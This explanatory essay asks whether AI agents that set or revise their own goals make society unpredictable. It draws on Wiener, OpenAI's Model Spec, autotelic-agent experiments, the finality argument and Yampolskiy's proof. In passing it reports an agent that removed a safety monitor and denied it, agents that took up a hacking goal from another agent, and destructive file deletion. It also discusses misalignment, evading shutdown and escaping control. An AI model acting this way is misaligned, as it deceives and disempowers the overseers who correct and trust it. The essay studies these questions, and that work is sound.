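# Whether AI Systems That Set Their Own Goals Create Unpredictable Consequences for Society

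## What is being claimed, and what do its terms mean?

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards an outcome and chooses the steps itself. People use agents to write software, book trips and manage records. Some researchers argue that agents make the future of society hard to foresee, because they interpret the instructions they receive, set intermediate goals and may pursue outcomes that nobody asked for. A reader can accept this account of how agents behave and still reject the conclusion about society.

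This worry predates AI systems that set their own goals. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) disputed the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what people have put into it. His evidence was a checkers program that used a record of past games to recalculate how much weight to give factors such as pieces gained or mobility. After 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, it could beat the person who had programmed it, sometimes with tactics that person had not foreseen. Wiener worried that a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so. He also worried that people might give machines the wrong purpose. For example, a bottle factory owner who programs the factory for maximum output may go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months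 earlier. He warned that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt must first make sure its purpose is the one "which we really desire" and not "a colorful imitation of it".

The checkers program did not choose its purpose of winning. Most of Wiener's argument requires only a machine that is free to choose its methods and an owner who has stated the aim badly. He went further in one passage, on slavery, where he wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". People can delegate more to machines now than they could in 1960. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, cites the length of software tasks that AI systems complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. That length has risen from seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours in May 2026.

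### How a language-model agent works

Most agents today run on a language model, a program that developers train to predict the next word or word fragment and then train further to follow instructions. By itself the model only produces text. A developer makes it an agent by supplying standing instructions, a task and a list of tools, which are programs that can search the web, run code, send an email or change a record. OpenAI (2025) describes the resulting loop in the October edition of its Model Spec, the public document on how it wants its models to behave. The model writes a message addressed to a tool. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. The model then processes the longer conversation and writes its next message, repeating this cycle until it marks its turn as finished. Because each result can change the next step, nobody has a full list of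 the steps when the agent starts.

### Five grades of goal-setting

People who say that an agent "sets its own goals" may mean any of five things, which differ in what an outside observer can't see. Suppose a hospital manager tells an agent to shorten the waiting list for knee operations.

In the mildest case, the agent chooses only the means. The manager has written that fewer than 200 people should be waiting longer than 18 weeks by the end of June, that the budget is fixed, and that the agent must not remove anyone from the list who still needs the operation. The agent might offer cancelled slots by text message or open an operating theatre on Saturdays. An observer cannot predict which it will do, but knows what counts as success and can check in June. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls this freedom over means solution autonomy and contrasts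 it with goal autonomy, the freedom to choose or revise the goal itself, "which only the human user possesses".

Hospitals remain fairly predictable even though managers give their staff solution autonomy every day. Reed and colleagues respond that AI agents are harder to predict than employees. An agent imitates causal reasoning and may mistake a correlation for a cause. Its tolerance for risk may differ from its user's in ways that are hard to detect, and its account of its own reasoning may be false.

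Few instructions are as exact as the one above. If the manager writes only "shorten the waiting list", the agent has to decide whether that means the number of names, the average wait or the longest wait. Removing people who failed to answer a letter would shorten the list, just as operating on them would. The observer is then unsure what the agent will aim for, as well as how it will get there. In an example from OpenAI's 2025 document, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. A machine can make this mistake without having any aim of its own, as Wiener's bottle factory did.

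Agents also form sub-goals, or instrumental goals, which they pursue because these help them reach another goal. The hospital agent needs anaesthetists to fill Saturday sessions, so it needs their rotas, and getting into the rota system becomes a temporary goal. Sub-goals extend what the agent acts on, so a manager who watches only the waiting list will not notice what it is doing to the rotas or what it has delegated to a second agent. Reed and colleagues warn that an agent may recruit untrustworthy assistants or break through constraints in its way. The safeguard in OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec is a "scope of autonomy", in which the user and assistant agree which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask. The permission expires after a set time.

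In all these cases, what the agent pursues still comes from the manager's words. Training can introduce another source. The developer might train the agent in simulated hospitals and score it by the number of names left on the list each week. If names disappeared in the simulation only when patients had surgery, an agent that pursued treating patients and one that pursued a short list would earn identical scores. In a real hospital, names can disappear in other ways, so the two agents would behave differently. An observer could then no longer rely on the manager's instruction, however clear, to tell what the agent is pursuing. Researchers use the term "misalignment" for such a difference between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend.

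OpenAI accepts in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave in unintended ways in new situations. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib make the broader claim that an agent's ultimate objectives emerge from its training, prompts and accumulated memories, a mixture that no human fully controls or observes.

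In the strongest sense, an agent that sets its own goals can choose or revise its final goals, the outcomes it pursues for their own sake. Such an agent might stop trying to shorten the list and work on preventing arthritis, or on something unconnected with hospitals. An observer who knew everything it had pursued so far could not tell from that what it would pursue next year. Levine places people at this end of a scale of agency that begins with the thermostat, because they choose their goals, revise them and pursue them for decades. Philosophers disagree about whether software could do the same; Wolfhart Totschnig argues that a generally intelligent machine could.

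Reed and colleagues' terms fit some of these cases better than others. Choosing means and forming sub-goals are solution autonomy, and revising a final goal would be goal autonomy. Interpretation has elements of both, because whoever decides what "shorter" means has decided part of the goal. An unintended goal from training is neither, since the agent did not choose to acquire it.

The claim that only the human user has goal autonomy describes how companies design agents, but an incident in July 2026 casts some doubt on it. Hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and according to Levine, they got that goal from another AI agent, not from a human. This is good evidence that an agent can work towards a goal that no person stated, but weak evidence that software picks final goals, since an agent can give others a goal as a step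 towards its own.

### OpenAI's 2026 Model Spec

Developers now ask for some of this freedom. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address", while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. OpenAI calls faithfulness to intent the foundation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, explains this as understanding what people want rather than following their instructions word for word. A model that met this standard would treat the manager's request as a request to get patients treated.

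*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI addresses two opposite ways a model's judgment can go wrong. A model that follows only the literal wording fails in cases its users did not anticipate, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own. OpenAI says the model should raise overlooked consequences and leave the decision to the person. It may point out that a user could regret an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision. By that standard, the hospital agent would report that many people on the list had not answered their letters and ask what to do about them.

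OpenAI lets its models interpret instructions and set sub-goals, but not choose their final goals. Under the 2025 edition, a model could pursue only goals that followed from the instructions that applied to it. OpenAI listed self-preservation, evading shutdown and accumulating resources among the aims a model must never pursue as ends in themselves. The restriction also covers benevolent aims. In March 2026 the company wrote that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal and not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously.

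Giving an AI system more judgment may make it less predictable. In 2025, OpenAI defended specific default rules on the ground that a model is less predictable for people when it works out its conduct from general principles on the fly. The 2026 revision puts more weight on values and drops most of the rules about style, but the shift is modest. Constantin reports that most rules remain as defaults, and Mowshowitz, who compared the editions, finds them philosophically and practically similar. He does regret that users can now override the rules on controlling side effects, which nobody could override before.

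The Model Spec is better evidence of what OpenAI intends than of what its agents will do. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company acknowledges its models do not yet fully reflect the document. Constantin notes that a week before the update, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

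### Actions, goals and social effects

OpenAI's account of harm minimisation includes considering the "foreseeable consequences" of a model's actions. How much an observer can foresee depends on what they are trying to predict. They may be unsure what an agent will do, what goal it is pursuing, or how society will change as a result, and being unsure about one of these doesn't imply being unsure about the others.

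A weak chess player facing a far stronger program cannot predict its moves, but knows its goal and can be nearly certain of losing. Researchers call this Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. An agent's actions can also be predictable when its goal is unknown. If the hospital agent texts every patient at nine each Monday, that pattern does not reveal whether it is trying to get patients treated or to keep a number low.

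An agent's predictability does not determine whether its effects on society are predictable. If a hospital has a fixed number of operating sessions, a scheduling agent may fill them in an order that is impossible to guess and still make little difference to how many knees the surgeons replace in a year. Now suppose that every hospital in a country installs the same agent, that testers understand it thoroughly, and that waiting times fall. Family doctors may start to refer patients they would once have told to wait, private clinics may close, or the government may cut the budget. Even complete knowledge of the agent would not be enough to predict these responses, because they depend on other people's decisions. Anyone who argues that an unpredictable agent makes society unpredictable therefore needs a further premise about how much the agent can affect and how people and institutions respond.

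*Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) classifies uncertainty differently because it concerns a person working alongside an agent. It separates uncertainty about the course of the agent's actions, about whether its outputs are sound, and about whether the objectives, constraints and abilities that govern it stay the same from one session to the next. The paper calls the last of these regime uncertainty. An agent's effective goal can change without the agent revising anything, because the vendor has updated the model or changed a safety policy, or because stored memories now steer it differently.

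Uncertainty also varies in depth. People face risk, in the strict sense, when they know the possible outcomes and the odds of each. If hospital records show that 6 patients in 100 miss their appointments, an agent that overbooks is taking a calculable risk. Its user can multiply the cost of each outcome by its probability and add up the results:

expected cost = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ

where each p is the probability of an outcome and each c its cost. Under deep uncertainty experts cannot agree on the possible outcomes, on their probabilities or on the model that links actions to outcomes, and so they cannot agree on what to put into the sum. The effect of such agents on a country's health service over twenty years is a plausible example. Both conditions can hold for one system. Testers can run an agent a thousand times and count how often it deletes a patient, while the long-run consequences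 of using it everywhere stay deeply uncertain. Deep uncertainty is not a forecast of harm either, since the outcomes in dispute may include very good ones.

### Whether software has goals at all

To take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance is to predict a system's behavior by treating it as having beliefs and goals and asking what it would sensibly do given both. This does not require believing that the system is conscious, and the stance is justified if its predictions are accurate. Some people object that software cannot have goals and that the goal belongs to the human who operates it. Levine thinks this is right for calculators and compilers but increasingly unhelpful for agents. When an agent books the wrong flight, Levine observes, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. The predictions depend on the system's beliefs as much as on its goals. A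 drone with the harmless goal of delivering a pizza will set it down in traffic if its map marks a highway as the destination.

Describing a device as having a goal can predict its behavior well, but only within limits. We can predict what a thermostat will do by saying it is trying to keep the room warm, until someone wires it to an air conditioner and it makes a cold room colder. Observers would have much more reason to attribute a goal to a system that kept succeeding after such changes.

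Economists define a goal precisely with a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible course of events. An agent has the goal that the function describes if, given its beliefs, it acts to maximize the expected value of that number. But observers see only behaviour, and the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs. For example, a hospital agent that removes patients from a list when they ignore a text message may be trying to shorten the list, with an accurate understanding of what silence means. Or it may be trying to get patients treated, but wrongly believe that those who don't reply have recovered. Correcting that belief would stop the deletions only if its goal was to get patients treated.

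Lawyers mainly disagree about responsibility. Arbel and colleagues quote Jack Balkin, who argued in 2015 that when a robot or an AI system injures someone, the law's main task is to decide which people hold the resulting rights and duties. They disagree with him, arguing that AI agents already make countless decisions that no human reviews and pursue goals that differ from those of their makers and users, so the law will need to give the agents incentives directly. Their reasons are practical, and they make no claim about consciousness.

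The two positions disagree more about blame than about prediction. A court could hold the hospital liable for every patient the agent deleted, and the hospital's engineers would still want to know whether the agent had been pursuing a low number. The sceptics have a stronger point about final goals. If "goal" is shorthand for a pattern that helps people predict a system, then when an agent appears to have revised its final goal, observers may only have described that goal wrongly from the start.

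## Can an AI system choose or change its own final goals?

Researchers have been building agents that pick their own goals for more than fifteen years. They call these agents autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal". Most are reinforcement learners, programs that learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as they can. An engineer normally writes the reward function for a particular task, such as winning a game, but an autotelic agent gives itself a goal, tries to reach it, and scores its own attempt. It learns a range of skills this way.

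### How an autotelic agent picks a goal

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define a goal as a pair:

g = (z, R)

Here z is a compact description of the goal, such as the coordinates where a block should end up, and R is a function that measures progress towards it. In each cycle, the agent observes its surroundings and draws a goal from its goal space, the set of all goals it can represent. It then follows a goal-conditioned policy, a learned rule that selects the next action based on the current situation and the goal. When the attempt ends, the agent uses R to score it and adjusts the policy. It can also learn from a failure by treating whatever it achieved as the goal. If a robot tried to push a block to the edge of a table and got it only halfway, the robot can still learn from the attempt how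 to push a block halfway. Finally, the agent updates its rule for choosing goals before the next cycle.

An agent that chose goals at random would waste time on trivial and impossible ones. Many designers therefore make it favour goals on which its success rate is changing. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, did this with a language-model agent in a small text-based world. The agent estimates its competence C at each goal, meaning its probability of success, and compares that with an earlier estimate:

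absolute learning progress = |C now − C earlier|

Suppose the agent's success rate at feeding a rabbit has risen from 30% to 50%, while its rate at opening a gate has fallen from 60% to 50%. It always manages to pick up a cup and never manages to fly. Each goal's score is the absolute change in its success rate, so the four goals score 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0. The agent picks goals in proportion to these scores, so it practises feeding the rabbit two-thirds of the time and opening the gate one-third of the time. Using the absolute change means that the agent returns to skills it is losing. Gaven and colleagues also had the agent choose goals at random, every time at the start and one time in five later on.

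This agent chooses what to practise next, but its designers set the rule it follows, which in effect makes learning quickly its final goal. Designers usually also set the range of goals an agent can choose from. Colas and colleagues found that most systems begin with ready-made goal descriptions or reward functions. Even systems that learn their own descriptions mostly draw goals from the range of results they already know, whereas people can imagine goals beyond their experience.

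Language models can widen the range of goals that an agent sets for itself. In *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (2023), Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues put an agent in a simulated kitchen with no list of goals. A version of ChatGPT proposed goals, described what the agent had achieved in each attempt, and judged whether it had succeeded. In 10,000 attempts the agent collected about 9,000 differently worded goals, while a comparison agent had only the 69 that the researchers had written for it. Some were abstract or odd, such as "waste food". The count overstates the variety, since "grab" and "pick up" can describe the same act, and ChatGPT's judgments about success were wrong about 9% of the time. The researchers also still had considerable influence over the goals through the prompt and the environment. The goals became more diverse when the researchers put more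 elaborate examples in the prompt, and the most complex goals were nearly all recipes because the simulated kitchen offered little else to do.

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) let a small language model write its own tasks and replace the ones a user gave it. Over many unsupervised runs, it programmed a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs for spotting square numbers, all common exercises in such models' training text. When it failed to record a finished task, it often set itself the same one again. Nachkov and colleagues hold that no system is absolutely open-ended, because its implementation and prompt always constrain the goals it generates.

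### Agents left running with no task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran each of six then-leading models as an agent three times. In the prompt, Szeider told every agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. An agent could store memories and message a human operator, who usually wrote only in reply, but it could not run code. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent's closing note from one cycle became its input for the next.

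Seven of the 18 agents set up projects. One of them, running OpenAI's o3, studied ant colonies, devised a route-finding algorithm with "negative pheromones" that mark bad paths, wrote a program to test it and then looked for bugs in the program. Four agents ran experiments on themselves. A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it reread its notes about itself first. The other seven wrote philosophy about their own nature. No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running past the end of its session.

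The type of activity an agent chose depended heavily on the model. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. An observer who knew which of these models was running could have predicted the type of activity, though hardly its specific subject. However, Szeider ran each model only three times and set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, at or near zero. That setting makes runs of the same model more alike. Even so, Grok 4's three runs fell into three different groups.

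Given more time, copies of one model can also develop very different histories. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) ran 13 Claude Opus 4.7 agents for 30 hours, each alone on one of 13 identical simulated islands. Every island had twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The software reset the island every hour, but the agents kept their notes. They built towers, went bowling with the rock and tested how jumping affected a throw. Eight of them climbed the highest point. One never got onto a raised platform and spent most of its time laying out pictures, including a butterfly and a sailboat. It was also the only agent whose notes lacked a particular technique for jumping while moving. An early discovery recorded in the notes can shape what an agent tries afterwards, so its later goals are harder to predict from its starting point. Some agents also found an effective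 technique that the simulator's designers did not know about.

The curiosity came partly from the researchers, who gave the agents a file describing them as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring. Agents in an office setting did much less. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models, many of them small, the files of invented public services, such as a hospital's ward plans and a city's budget proposals. In 1,800 runs with an open-ended prompt, such as "Do what you want," the agents read the files 96.9% of the time but produced a document or set themselves a task only 18.7% of the time. When the prompt asked for a short summary of the files, they produced something in 86% of runs.

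Here too, the choice of model mattered most. Gemma-3-12B produced nothing in any open-ended run, while Apertus-8B produced something in 90% of them, though often boilerplate. Kozachek and Srivastava found that the models ranked in much the same order in an almost empty workspace (a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would be an identical order). A model's general readiness to act therefore seems fairly predictable from one setting to another. Inactivity is harder to interpret because the agents had no way to ask a user for instructions. In about a third of the open-ended runs, the model wrote that it needed an instruction, so some runs that might have ended in a question were counted as doing nothing.

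When models select goals, most select more narrowly than people. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a potion-brewing game. In each of 144 rounds, a player chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe. People tended to work through the potions and then rehearse them in turn. Most models kept returning to a potion they had just chosen, and three of the five favoured the easy recipes more than people did. Separate runs of the same model also varied little. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the game, but their scores fell on a surprise test that covered all the potions. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer to human behaviour.

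None of these experiments shows an agent adopting a new final goal. The prompts invited the agents to explore or do as they liked, so an agent that built a tower may have been following its prompt. To show more than that, an experimenter would have to find a goal that lasted after the instructions changed, or that an agent pursued even when it interfered with its assigned task. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes built-in curiosity, which only rewards an agent for certain kinds of solution, from an interest in the task itself. An agent with such an interest might reframe the task or pursue something useless to its users, and could escape human control.

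### The finality argument

Many writers on the long-term risks of AI think a rational agent would refuse to change its final goal even if it were able to. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls their reasoning the finality argument and attributes it to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, among others. It runs as follows:

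1. A rational agent has a well-defined final goal. Without one, it would have no grounds for preferring any action to any other.
2. It judges every action by how well that action serves the final goal it has now.
3. Changing the final goal is also an action, and a harmful one by this standard, because afterwards the agent would stop working towards the present goal.
4. No higher goal could justify the change, since a final goal is by definition the highest.
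5. A rational agent will therefore never choose to change its final goal.

If U is the utility function the agent has now and V is a possible replacement, the agent compares two expected values:

E[U | keep U] > E[U | switch to V]

U appears on both sides because the agent decides before the switch. Bostrom's best-known example is an AI whose final goal is to make paper clips. Suppose it expects to make a million clips if it keeps that goal and a thousand if it switches to making staples. Switching might also produce a billion staples, but the AI gives them no value when it decides.

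The argument covers only changes that an agent would choose. Developers could still retrain it, and it could acquire a goal by accident in training or drift away from one during a long task. Within those limits, the argument implies that an AI with an absurd goal would pursue it without end. Bostrom imagines the paper-clip AI converting the whole universe. More hopefully, an AI that really had the goal of serving humanity would be just as persistent.

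### Totschnig's reply

People sometimes abandon a political cause for their family, or the reverse, so it seems odd that a more intelligent machine could not make a similar change. Defenders of the finality argument answer that evolution and social pressure have left most people with competing drives and no true final goal, while engineers can give a machine a single clear one. Critics also object that never changing a final goal looks irrational, and defenders reply that we should not expect an AI to share human sensibilities. Totschnig accepts that both answers have some force, but he disputes their underlying assumption that an agent's final goal is separate from what it believes about the world.

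Totschnig first points out that an AI with the goal of making paper clips needs to know what counts as a paper clip. He takes a puzzle from the philosopher Steve Petersen, who asks whether a bent piece of wire is still a paper clip once the AI has used up all the paper and all the people who might clip it. An AI that answered no would not fill the universe with bent wire. A technical specification would not settle the matter for good, because technical terms rest on scientific theories, which can change. The definition of a metre, for instance, depends on the terms "light", "vacuum" and "second". Someone ordered today to collect phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, would have to decide whether to give up or to work out what whoever gave the order would have wanted. An agent that keeps learning may face the same choice about its own goal.

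Defenders can answer that the agent still has its original goal and has only come to understand it better. This lets them keep the wording of their conclusion but makes it much less useful for prediction. An observer who knows that an AI's goal is "serve humanity", but not what the AI will come to mean by it, knows rather little about what it will aim for. Bostrom himself recognises that an AI might go through something like a scientific revolution and find that its old ways of thinking about values were confused.

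Totschnig's second point is that an AI with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. It would know, he argues, that a goal has authority only if some value supports it, and it would drop a goal that no value it recognised could justify. He calls this argument incontrovertible, but one step is disputable. An AI might understand why people think goals need justification and still go on making paper clips, just as someone can understand the rules of a religion without feeling bound by them. The argument works only if recognising a goal as unjustified would weaken the AI's motivation to pursue it, and philosophers disagree about whether such judgments motivate even human beings.

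### Dennis's computational objections

The computer scientist Louise Dennis (2020) rejects the finality argument for different reasons in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a commentary on Totschnig's article. Not every AI system has a quantity to maximise. In AI planning, which represents the world in symbols, a goal is usually a state of affairs that the system either has or has not brought about. A system whose goal was "enough paper clips" could stop once it had them. These systems need not have a final goal at all, although the field has no agreed method for letting them add new goals. The first premise also fits today's language-model agents poorly, since they do not normally consult an explicit utility function before they act.

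Even a system that does maximise something has limited time, memory and knowledge. It may take a good enough action because finding the best one would take too long, or a safe action with a lower expected value. It also chooses using a model of the world, and Dennis points out that a perfect model would have to be as complex as the world itself. So an agent that avoided every action it expected to alter its utility function could still alter it by mistake. For example, it might rewrite part of its own code to run faster and unknowingly alter the part that counts paper clips. The finality argument shows what a perfect reasoner would avoid, but no real system reasons perfectly. Dennis doesn't estimate how often a very capable agent would make such a mistake, and an agent that expected such errors would have a reason to guard against them.

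Dennis also disputes Totschnig's claim that full autonomy requires an agent to be able to change its final goal. An AI with the fixed final goal of serving humanity might make paper clips until there were enough, then move on to something more useful. Most people watching it would call it fully autonomous. Dennis is also not convinced that a rigid paper-clip maximiser is impossible. Our difficulty in imagining something both superintelligent and so inflexible may only show the limits of our imagination.

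Dennis agrees with Totschnig that values matter, and asks how a programmer might represent them. One option is a higher-level function that selects the agent's current goal. Another is a set of constraints, as in a proposed "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons, which could veto a target under the laws of war. Values represented as constraints limit how an agent pursues its goals but do not give it new ones.

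### Predicting an agent whose goals may change

If the finality argument is right, an observer who has correctly identified an agent's final goal can rely on that goal staying the same however capable the agent becomes. This makes the agent easier to predict but no safer, since the paper-clip AI is dangerous even though its goal never changes. If Totschnig is right, knowledge of the goal goes out of date as the agent learns, and he thinks nobody can predict what view of the world a learning AI will form. He concludes that people need not fear a paper-clip AI but cannot count on an obedient one either. His argument doesn't apply to narrow systems, such as a self-driving car that can learn only about road traffic and so will not come to question its goal of driving.

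For Dennis, an agent's predictability depends largely on where its values come from. If developers could specify the right values and make them permanent, the agent could adopt and drop goals freely within known limits, and observers could at least predict what it would not do. If the agent works out its own values, observers can no longer rely on that prediction.

Changing goals are sometimes predictable. Gaven and colleagues' agent changes its goal constantly, yet anyone who knows its selection rule and recent success rates can calculate how likely it is to practise each goal next. Nobody has a comparable rule for the agent Totschnig describes. He considers four accounts of where values come from (the objective world, reason, evolution or the agent's own will) and expects a general AI to change its original goal under all four. If values are objective facts that any sufficiently informed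 mind would discover, a person who knew those facts could predict roughly where the agent would end up, but knowing more about the world would not help if values come from the agent's own will.

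## If an agent's goal is known, can its actions be predicted?

An observer who knows an agent's final goal, and can rely on it staying the same, may still be unable to predict the agent's next action. The standard example is a novice playing chess against a program that beats world champions. On a typical turn, the novice sees ten reasonable moves for the program and cannot tell which is best, so the novice gives each a probability of about 10%. Over forty turns, that makes 10⁴⁰ possible sequences of moves, yet the novice can be 99% sure of losing.

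Entropy puts numbers on this contrast. It measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

The novice has 3.3 bits of uncertainty about the next move but less than 0.1 bits about the result of the whole game. Being much less certain of an agent's next action than of the final outcome is characteristic of Vingean uncertainty.

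Now suppose a computer picks each move at random, using the odds the novice gave to the strong program's possible moves. The novice is exactly as unsure of the next move as before, but no longer has a reason to expect defeat, because the computer's moves aren't chosen to win. If two such programs played each other, nobody could predict the moves or the winner. If the strong program gives up its queen for no visible reason, the novice should worry because the sacrifice probably helps it win, whereas the same move by the random program is probably a blunder.

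Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, gives the everyday example of a friend driving a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but confidently predicts that they will reach the airport. That prediction depends on believing that the friend wants them to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough to follow it. One reader replied that this isn't strange, because anyone can predict that a thermostat will keep a room at 20°C without being able to predict when the heating will come on.

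Knowing an agent's goal lets us predict the result only when the agent is able to reach that goal. A heater set to 20°C warms a room to that temperature only if it is strong enough for the weather. When two equally strong chess programs play each other, spectators know that both are trying to win but can't predict which one will. A hospital manager who knows that an agent is trying to shorten the waiting list can't be sure that the list will shrink if the hospital is short of surgeons.

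### How the setting matters

An agent can surprise people without being smarter than they are. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, discusses agents whose strategies people cannot all think of in advance. The classic cause is superior intelligence, but an agent that is less competent than people overall can also use strategies they did not think of if it searches among options that people find hard to explore. Cloos and colleagues' island agents may be an example, since they found a technique that the simulator's designers did not know about.

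Whether people can think of every strategy an agent might use depends on how many actions the setting allows and how well they understand it. Tic-tac-toe has so few possible moves that anyone who knows the basic strategy can draw against a perfect player. Chemistry is vast, but people understand it well enough to be confident that no agent will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. Human psychology is both vast and poorly understood, so an agent trying to persuade people could surprise them in far more ways.

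In the strong form of uncontainability, people would not recognise a winning strategy even if they saw it beforehand. Someone in the eleventh century might understand a plan to cool a house with river water, but would not understand a sketch of an air conditioner, because nobody then knew the facts that explain why it works.

Developers can make an agent more predictable by limiting the actions available to it. If a hospital agent can only reorder a fixed set of appointments, its manager can foresee most of what it might do. An agent that can send email and search the web has far more ways to pursue its goal. Limits only help if the agent can't get around them. Arbital gives the hypothetical example of a tic-tac-toe program that turns its own circuits into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent.

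### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict which actions a smarter-than-human system will take, even if they know its final goals. It has four steps:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
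3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

A chess novice cannot predict a strong program's move in every position, because a novice who could would be able to play those moves and be as good as the program. Yampolskiy notes that the developers of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov, could predict only that it would try to win, not what it would do on each turn.

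The second and third steps are weaker if the person has help. Someone who is bad at chess can still predict the program's move by giving an exact copy the current position and reading off its answer. Yampolskiy could answer that the copy made the prediction and the person only read it out. The proof would then hold, but only for predictions people make unaided, and engineers can use computers. Copying has practical limits, though. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the copy would need the same random numbers. It would also need the same inputs, which for an agent can include emails that other people haven't written yet.

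People can sometimes predict a decision that they could not have worked out themselves. A chess fan who has memorised a champion's favourite opening can predict the first few moves without understanding them. If an AI agent at a hospital has to submit its plan for approval and then sticks to it, the manager can predict what the agent will do even if the manager could not have devised the plan.

The conclusion also does not rule out predicting most of a superintelligence's decisions. A person who predicted nineteen in twenty would not have to be its equal, since the one they missed might be the most important. People can also predict some kinds of action. Even a weak chess player knows that a champion will not overlook a checkmate on the next move. Agents with very different goals may take some of the same intermediate steps, which would make those steps easier to predict.

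Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can be better than chance, and these can be useful even when individual actions can't be predicted. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes a patient's record once in a million tasks, and a country's hospitals give it 50 million tasks a year. Officials can expect about 50 wrongful deletions a year without knowing which patients will be affected. Großmann (2026) therefore warns in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that near-perfect behaviour may not be good enough at scale. The forecast assumes that the errors are independent. If they all come from one flaw, a country might have none for years and then thousands in a week.

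Yampolskiy proposes measuring unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, which compares an observer's beliefs before and after seeing an action:

surprise = Σ after × log₂(after ÷ before)

Here "before" and "after" are the probabilities the observer gives to each possibility. Suppose an observer thinks an unknown chess player is equally likely to be a master or a beginner, then sees a brilliant sacrifice and becomes 90% sure that the player is a master. The surprise is about 0.53 bits. If the observer already knows that a player is moving at random, even strange moves produce no surprise of this kind, because they reveal nothing new about the player. The measure therefore distinguishes clever moves from random ones. Yampolskiy's rule of thumb, that surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence, is less convincing, because even a superintelligence would not surprise anyone at tic-tac-toe.

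### Predicting the outline without the details

In 1993, Vinge had made the bolder claim that the world superhuman intelligence creates is unknowable. Bostrom and the physicist Michael Nielsen disagreed, in replies that Yampolskiy quotes at length.

Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He thought that if several independent agents were competing, forecasters could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. He also thought that a superintelligence would have the technology to reshape the world to suit its values, and that people would be in a position to influence those values. He therefore suggested that forecasters could predict much more by listing the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time and working out what kind of world each would lead to.

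This is Vingean uncertainty on the largest scale, and the forecaster needs to know the same things. The forecast holds only if the superintelligence has one of the values on the list, keeps it (which Totschnig doubts it would), and has no equal that wants something else. Even then, the forecast could lack detail. Someone who knew that a superintelligence valued pleasure above everything would still not know what a universe arranged to maximise pleasure looks like.

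Nielsen, making a more modest case, took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable" and thought it ridiculous to claim that nobody could make useful predictions about a world dominated by AI. Predictions might become much less reliable, but people could at least rule out some futures, beginning with those that break the laws of physics. That is hard to dispute, though physics permits most of the futures that people hope for or fear.

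Vinge still had the intuition that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but he admitted that he had no decisive argument for it and found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He was more willing to defend a milder claim, that once superhuman minds exist, progress will differ in kind from earlier progress and be harder to understand. Bostrom and Nielsen could accept most of this claim.

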